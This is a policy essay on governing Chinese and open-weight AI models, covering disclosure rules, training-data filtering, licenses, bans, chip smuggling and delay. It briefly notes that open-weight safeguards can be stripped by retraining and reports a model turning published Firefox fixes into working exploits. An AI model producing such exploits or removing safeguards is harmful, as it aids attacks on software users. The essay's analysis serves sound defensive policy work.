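In November 2026, Reuters reported that officials were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the aim was to discourage companies from relying on these models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. A company could keep using a Chinese model such as Kimi as long as it disclosed that it did. The proposal therefore depends entirely on signal value. Because the rule doesn't block access to the models, a company can't get around it by finding another way to access them.

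Requiring companies to report whether they use Chinese models could easily backfire. Suppose 200 large companies have to report. If ten say they use Chinese models, customers and members of Congress can single them out. But if 120 do, the other 80 learn that most of their competitors are saving money this way and that it seems respectable. The second outcome is plausible. In October, Chinese models took the top three places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical of large companies, so it is uncertain how many large companies use Chinese models. A government that wants to shame the companies that do should first find out confidentially whether they are a small minority.

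A one-line notice would also be a crude signal, because it would make Airbnb look the same as a company that sends its customers' messages to a server in China. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service system, but told Reuters that most of its AI runs on American models. It said it runs the few Chinese ones only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. Officials should ask where a model runs if they are worried about data, and how much of the company's work relies on it if they are worried about dependence.

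Companies might also avoid the notice by buying a model that another developer built on a Chinese one. The coding tool Cursor, for example, offers Composer 2, which its American developer built on a version of Kimi. If the rule covered only models labeled as Chinese, Cursor's customers could say that they use none. Covering every descendant of a Chinese model would require companies to trace the origins of their suppliers' models, which some suppliers may prefer not to disclose.

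Disclosure might still provide useful information. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the idea as a step toward managing the risks. Companies that speak openly now can draw scrutiny. After a DoorDash co-founder said that the delivery company sends some internal tasks to Kimi, DoorDash received a letter from a congressional investigation. Other executives may have concluded that it is safer to say nothing, and a disclosure duty that applied to every company would remove that advantage. But regulators could collect the same information privately, and companies would have less reason to mislead them if they did not expect to be shamed for their use.

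Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposal was gaining support or would become a formal rule. If it becomes a rule, the best test of its effect would be to compare the use of Chinese models at companies just above the size threshold for reporting with the use at companies just below it.

### What developers leave out

Anyone with enough skill and data can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a developer that wants a lasting limit has to leave the dangerous ability out of the model, or at least make it hard to add.

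Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, 2026, 12 days before it published the weights. The Next Web reported at the time that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent as a result. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model still gained 48 percentage points. The lower score might mean some inconvenience for an attacker, but the restricted model would still be far more useful to him than its unrestricted predecessor.

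Casper and colleagues help explain why it is difficult to keep a model from learning to hack. In the studies they review, filtering a whole scientific field out of the training data can lastingly reduce what a model knows about it, and two teams sharply reduced knowledge related to biological weapons this way. Filtering works less well for narrower topics or for habits such as rudeness. One attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss had little effect. Researchers have not settled whether filtering can remove abilities that are closely tied to useful ones. Casper and colleagues give hacking as an example, since someone who can find a flaw to fix it can also find one to exploit. If Moonshot had removed everything that could help an attacker, Kimi would probably have been a worse programmer.

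Filtering can take little computing power. One method used less than 1 percent as much as training the model did, although it also removed many harmless documents. The larger problem is that a mistake may show up only at the end of training, when the developer has to choose between releasing the model anyway and starting again. A commercial developer with a competitor a few weeks behind will be tempted to release it.

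A score from the day of release also doesn't show how much the limit will hinder someone who tries to undo it, for example by retraining the model on the missing material. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend that testers modify a model as an attacker might and then measure it again. If retraining brought K3.1 Pro back to 90 percent for $500, Moonshot's limit would stop very few attackers. If it cost $5 million and required a team of specialists, the limit would stop most criminals, though not a government.

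### Terms in model licenses

Developers can also attach conditions to the weights they publish. Kimi K3's license requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Meta's Llama license has a restrictive commercial clause. Unlike with a government license, anyone can download the weights without applying, and the developer has to find and pursue those who break the terms.

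A license clause aimed at large hosts has a reasonable chance of working. A cloud company that offers Moonshot's Kimi model has to advertise it, so Moonshot can find out, and the company has money that Moonshot could sue for. A term that forbids users to attack computers is much weaker, because the developer can't see what people do on their own machines and an attacker is already breaking laws more serious than a license term.

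There is little public evidence that anyone enforces either kind of term. Sharma describes Moonshot's clause without mentioning a lawsuit or a canceled agreement. She notes that the company's revenue from its own paid service has reportedly tripled since K3's release. The clause may have contributed by making it harder for others to sell access to the model, but customers may simply have come because K3 was good. Hosts could also be signing agreements privately, in which case the terms would be working without any court records.

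Even an effective license clause mainly protects the developer's income. It gives Moonshot, not the American government, a say in which large companies may host Kimi. A safety agency that wanted conditions on hosting would have to impose its own.

### Choosing a rule for published models

A general ban on a model that is already public would mostly affect people who obey it. It would make American companies move to other models, which suits a government concerned about trade or dependence. It would also deprive a company like Hugging Face of a useful tool during an attack, while the attacker would keep his copy.

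Such a ban might also be unlawful. Sharma doubts that the government could lawfully stop Americans from downloading weights, but Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect the weights themselves. The courts have never settled the question for weights or for encryption software.

Banning the model on government systems is easier to justify. The government controls its own purchases, the ban hardly restricts anyone else, and agencies can replace a model quickly. Justifying a wider ban would need evidence about a particular model, such as a test showing that it helps novices make a biological weapon. Even then, officials should expect the ban to reduce casual and commercial use, and prepare for attacks by people who have kept a copy.

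Licensing makes sense for cloud companies that run very large models. A government could let any such company offer Kimi if the company identified its biggest customers, watched for attacks and kept records. This would restore some of the monitoring that disappears when a developer publishes weights, at least for models too large to run at home. Licensing everyone who downloads the weights would be much worse, because it would mean vetting an enormous number of people, most of whom want to do something harmless. Just Security makes a related objection to export controls, that they would make developers check who their users are and so destroy the open access that makes these models valuable.

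Regulators usually have no cloud company to license for smaller models, so dropping the restriction is the most sensible choice. Ordinary criminal law still applies to what people do with the models. The officials who would have tracked down copies could instead help hospitals and water companies fix their software.

### Choosing a rule for unreleased models

Before release, only one company has to comply, and officials know which one. The decision to release also matters more than it would for a hosted model, because nobody can reverse it. Both conditions favor licensing. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), another article by MacCarthy, favors mandatory safety tests for every model over a ban on Chinese ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly recommends selective openness over an all-or-nothing choice.

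One condition of a license could be a staged release, in which the developer hosts the model for a few months before publishing the weights. A trial like this is worth having when:

*q* × *d* × *H* > *m* × *B*

Here *q* is the chance that the model has a serious danger that nobody has noticed, *d* is the chance that the trial reveals it, and *H* is the harm that holding back the weights would then prevent. The trial lasts *m* months, and *B* is what the public loses each month by not having the weights. Suppose the harm would be $10 billion, the trial has an even chance of finding the danger, and each of its three months costs the public $100 million. The trial is then worthwhile if the chance of a hidden danger is above 6 percent. *B* may be fairly small, since most people can use the hosted version in the meantime, but it includes the delay to research that needs the weights themselves.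 *H* is lower if another company has already published an equally dangerous model.

A size threshold like the one in the January 2025 rule would be a poor way to decide who needs a license, because small models can also do harm. Its advantage is that developers know before training whether they will need one. A government could use size to choose which models to test, also test specialized models such as those trained on biological data, and decide from the results whether the developer may publish the weights.

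American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that block speech before it is published. Mark and Scher conclude that a restriction on releasing open models would be a prior restraint imposed by an agency. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. The deadlines and quick appeals that protect license applicants from political pressure would also serve as First Amendment protections.

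A complete ban on publishing powerful weights would be simpler to administer, but it would stop safe releases along with dangerous ones. NTIA warned that restrictions could slow research on AI safety and drive investment and talent to countries with looser rules. At the other extreme, a government could leave the decision to developers. Moonshot removed some hacking material, which suggests that some developers will limit their models voluntarily but may stop well short of what a safety agency would want.

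An American license requirement binds Meta and Nvidia, which publish models of their own, but not Moonshot, a Chinese company. As with encryption in the 1990s, a strict rule could leave foreign companies supplying products that American ones may not. If an American agency refuses to let Meta publish a model and Moonshot publishes an equally dangerous one the next week, Meta loses its users and the refusal prevents almost no harm. The agency should therefore be able to review a refusal as soon as an equivalent model becomes available. If it expects that to happen within weeks, it would gain more by persuading Beijing to require the same tests than by making its own tests stricter.

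## How the choice depends on who evades and what delay is worth

Studies of app bans and piracy count ordinary users. This works fairly well for piracy, because a film company loses about as much from one viewer who doesn't pay as from another. But much of the feared harm from AI would come from a few people, and a rule can fail to stop them even if it stops most others.

### A thousand users, ten of them dangerous

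The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 people who want to use a hosted model, 10 are dangerous and 990 are lawful users. A rule stops 60 percent of the lawful users, or 594 people, but only 10 percent of the dangerous ones, or one person. Without the rule, the 10 dangerous people would together do $1 million of harm a year. Each lawful user the rule stops loses $300 a year, even after turning to the next-best option.

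| | Everyone does equal harm | The ten do all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per harmful person | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Harm the rule prevents | $595,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss to lawful users | $178,200 | $178,200 |
| **Net effect** | **+$416,800** | **−$78,200** |

A survey would find the same thing in both cases, that the rule stopped 59.5 percent of users. Yet the rule is clearly worth having in the first case and does more harm than good in the second. (Counting the trouble that the remaining 396 lawful users take to evade the rule would make it look somewhat worse in both.)

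When the ten do all the harm, the result can depend on a single person. If the rule stopped two of them instead of one, it would prevent $200,000 of harm, for a net benefit of $21,800. But the share of all users stopped would rise only from 59.5 to 59.6 percent. Brown and colleagues' estimate of how much pornography viewing fell had a margin of error of about three points, so even a study as good as theirs couldn't detect a change of 0.1 points.

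Licensing reduces the loss to lawful users. If 500 of the 594 get licenses, at $50 a year each in fees and trouble, and the other 94 still give up, the combined loss falls from $178,200 to $53,200. But vetting could fail, and the one dangerous person whom the ban would have stopped could get a license too. The table compares a ban and a licensing system each with having no rule, so dropping the rule always scores zero.

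| Harm per dangerous user | Does vetting work? | Keep the ban | License | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Yes | −$168,200 | −$43,200 | Drop |
| $100,000 | Yes | −$78,200 | +$46,800 | License |
| $100,000 | No | −$78,200 | −$53,200 | Drop |
| $1 million | Yes | +$821,800 | +$946,800 | License |
| $1 million | No | +$821,800 | −$53,200 | Keep |

A ban does best when each dangerous user could do enormous harm and nobody can reliably tell who is dangerous. Licensing does best when officials can tell and the system is cheap to run, which in the second row means less than $46,800 a year. Dropping the rule is best when the harm is small, or when neither a ban nor vetting keeps out enough of the people who would cause it.

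A good substitute reduces both the harm a ban prevents and the loss it imposes on lawful users. Suppose everyone can download a model that does nine-tenths of what the restricted one does. The 594 lawful users then lose only a tenth as much, but the dangerous person can still do nine-tenths of the harm he planned. With $100,000 of harm per dangerous user, the ban's net loss falls from $78,200 to $7,820. Enforcement costs the same as before, so a ban that was once worth enforcing may no longer be.

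### What got past the chip controls

The example assumes that nine in ten dangerous users get through. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The would-be buyers include some of China's richest companies, so these controls offer a way to test whether determined evaders succeed that often.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because Epoch AI had to guess how much smuggling nobody noticed.

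Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. For the first, it started with the diverted or missing chips described in indictments and news investigations, which were equal to almost 300,000 H100s. It discounted these for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled them up on the assumption that investigators detect roughly a quarter of smuggling, a rate based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000. The estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both drew on an older study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

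Trade records are also consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records to identify other routes, including purchases by universities.

Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in foreign data centers, which was generally legal before the November 2026 rule on remote access. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. He also describes financing documents suggesting that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. In the documents' account, the landlord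 is a company that distributes drones, and its supplier was part of a business that sells alcohol online. Moonshot disputes the documents.

So determined buyers still got chips, but fewer than they wanted and at higher prices. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. If that was a third of China's total, China had only about 9 percent of the world's supply, even with the smuggling. Resale prices may have been one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and at double the price a laboratory gets half as many chips for its money. *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026) reports that a Financial Times investigation put resale prices at several times the normal price.

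Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls will largely fail to hold back Chinese AI, because developers such as DeepSeek adapt by making their software more efficient. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. But Beijing caused some of the shortage itself by restricting imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, after Washington allowed sales to resume in July 2025. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought if both governments had let them.

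Sorting evaders into those a rule stops and those it doesn't can be misleading, as the chip record shows, because a rule can delay an evader without stopping it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A rule that halves a laboratory's supply of chips can therefore delay its next model, much as repeated account closures can slow distillation. But that record gives little reason to expect a leaky rule to stop a one-off attack.

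### Licensed chips that few buyers received

Until January 2026, the Commerce Department presumed that it would refuse applications to export Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from the generation before Blackwell, to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced that presumption with case-by-case decisions. An exporter could ship to China no more than half as many chips as it had shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples before export.

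The government also wanted payment. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a higher tariff on chips with the same performance thresholds came at the same time, and Chatham House gives the rate as 25 percent. That rate should have appealed to buyers who had been paying smugglers 50 to 100 percent extra.

But deliveries of the chips remained negligible in July, even as the number of licensed buyers grew, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. China had its own approval process for imports. By August, it had let in some H200s but required companies to keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy, thought to be up to 100,000 each, outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

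Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. The company gave no reason, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China under the new policy.

Price probably wasn't the main obstacle. Beijing's limits kept out chips that American officials had approved, a risk for any licensing system whose customers live under another government. The licenses also didn't cover the chips that many buyers wanted most. Epoch AI estimates that roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were newer Blackwell chips. An AI developer that licensed only last year's model to engineers in Beijing would have the same problem, because engineers who wanted this year's model would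 keep using resellers.

The payment terms also give a government a reason to approve sales without making the chips any less useful to an army. A 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would bring in $600 million. A fee is easier to justify if it pays for vetting.

Better vetting was needed for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rented them to Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly formed Singapore company took over its ownership. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. According to Grunewald, it then imported at least 136,000 chips, more than three times as many as entered mainland China under the new licenses.

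In a late 2025 audit, Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of those chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even if every chip is where it should be, a company with $5.7 million that orders billions of dollars' worth of chips should be questioned about who is paying. Megaspeed didn't need a license, because on paper it wasn't Chinese. There would be similar companies under a licensing system for AI models, and the example of the ten dangerous users shows how much depends on catching them.

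### What a few months are worth

Even if everyone will eventually have an equivalent product, a rule that delays it can be worth having. Its value can be written as:

*T* × (*h* − *k*) + *g* × *R*

*T* is the number of months before people can freely get an equivalent. In each of those months, the rule prevents harm worth *h* and imposes a burden of *k* on lawful users and enforcers. *R* is the expected harm once the equivalent arrives if nobody has prepared for it, and *g* is the share of that harm that defenders prevent by using the extra time.

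Suppose a rule causes a four-month delay that prevents $10 million of harm a month and costs $15 million a month. On those figures alone, the rule loses $20 million. But if the harm afterwards would be $500 million and defenders use the four months to prevent a tenth of it, that adds $50 million, for a net gain of $30 million. If the delay lasts only two months and defenders have barely started, so that they prevent only 1 percent of the later harm, the rule loses $5 million. The benefit is also smaller if some attackers get around the rule during the delay, because they can exploit flaws that defenders haven't yet fixed.

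For many AI restrictions, *T* depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Researchers have measured the lag in several ways. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a similar index for hacking and defending computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of individual skills and of complete attacks on simulated networks. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

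| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
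| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

A rule against hacking should use the cyber figures. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, and that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivaled the American leaders on key tests. His estimate could still be right, because a model can do well on general tests and still be behind at hacking. But both cyber measurements came before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the current lag could be shorter.

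The lag may also be changing. AISI found gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. It most recently compared open-weight models with closed ones released by February 2026, before two closed models made unusually large advances in April. AISI warns that the result doesn't predict how quickly others will match those advances. On Raschka's index, the closed leader on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and Kimi scored 337, but nobody can yet say how long an open-weight model will take to reach 368.

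Part of the lag passes before a rule takes effect. The June order reached Anthropic three days after the company released its models. If a rule takes three months to write and the lag is four months, the rule gains only one month of delay. The gap between the best American and Chinese open-weight models also suggests what cooperation with Beijing might be worth, since people who could download only American models would currently be about three months further behind.

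What defenders achieve in that time depends on how quickly they can fix flaws, which is much slower than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 percent were marked as fixed. Some of the others may be minor, recent or already fixed without anyone updating the ledger. But if the 217 fixes were made in the seven months since Project Glasswing began in April, an extra four months at the same pace would yield only about 124 more.

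Writing a fix doesn't end the danger either, because publishing it can help attackers until users install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October experiment in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

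This supports the case for adaptation, but it also means a government shouldn't count on defenders to use a delay well without its help. Paying more people to check reports, write fixes and install updates would raise *g*. A government that restricts a model for four months without doing any of this may get only the first part of the formula, which was a loss in the example.

### Expiry dates and review triggers

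Policymakers face what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose people to serious harm. Policymakers can reduce the first danger by deciding in advance when a rule will end or what would make them reconsider it.

An expiry date ends a rule on a set day unless somebody renews it. This guards against neglect, such as the weak encryption option that many websites still accepted 15 years after it had lost its legal purpose. A review trigger is an event that obliges officials to reconsider a rule, which guards against sudden change. Open-weight models are three to seven months behind on most measures, so a two-year ban on one model could, for most of its term, restrict something that anyone can download. Six months would be a more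 reasonable term.

It matters what happens if nobody acts. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended a rule that extended export controls to affiliates of certain blacklisted companies. Unless the bureau extended the suspension, it would end on November 9, 2026, and the restriction would return. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would instead keep limits on sales of Blackwell chips to China in force for at least 18 months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A minimum term stops a president from trading the limits away in a negotiation, but it also keeps them in place if they stop working.

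Whether a rule should continue or end by default depends on which mistake is easier to correct. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. His institute wants governments to be able to halt AI development, but one can accept his point without sharing that aim. If ending a rule would let a developer publish dangerous weights, the rule should continue until someone has reviewed it. A rule on a hosted model can safely end by default more often, because the developer can close access again.

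Officials shouldn't wait for an attack before they review a rule, or treat a quiet period as proof that it works. If there were a 5 percent chance of a serious attack each month without any rule, six months would still pass without one about 74 percent of the time. It is better to use triggers that testers can check deliberately. These are specimens, and the numbers in them would need to fit the particular rule:

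| Option | Trigger | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | An independent laboratory finds that a downloadable model matches the restricted one on named dangerous tasks | The ban ends in 30 days unless officials show what it still prevents |
| License | Testers posing as barred buyers get licenses in more than two of 50 attempts | Officials issue no new licenses until they have fixed the vetting |
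| Drop | An independent laboratory finds that a new hosted model lets novices carry out an attack that no available model makes possible | The developer limits the model to vetted users during a 30-day review |

An independent laboratory should run the tests that can trigger a ban, because the developer, like Anthropic after the June order, has an interest in the result. Officials should also choose the test tasks before the ban begins, or each side will pick the ones that suit it.

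Fifty attempts would usually catch a bad licensing system. If officials wrongly approved 10 percent of barred buyers, the testers would set off the trigger about 89 percent of the time. If officials approved only 2 percent, a false alarm would occur about 8 percent of the time. The testers would need convincing paperwork and foreign companies with plausible owners, because real barred buyers would use them.

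The trigger for restoring a dropped rule works only while the developer controls the model. For an open-weight model, the laboratory has to run the same test before the developer publishes the weights.
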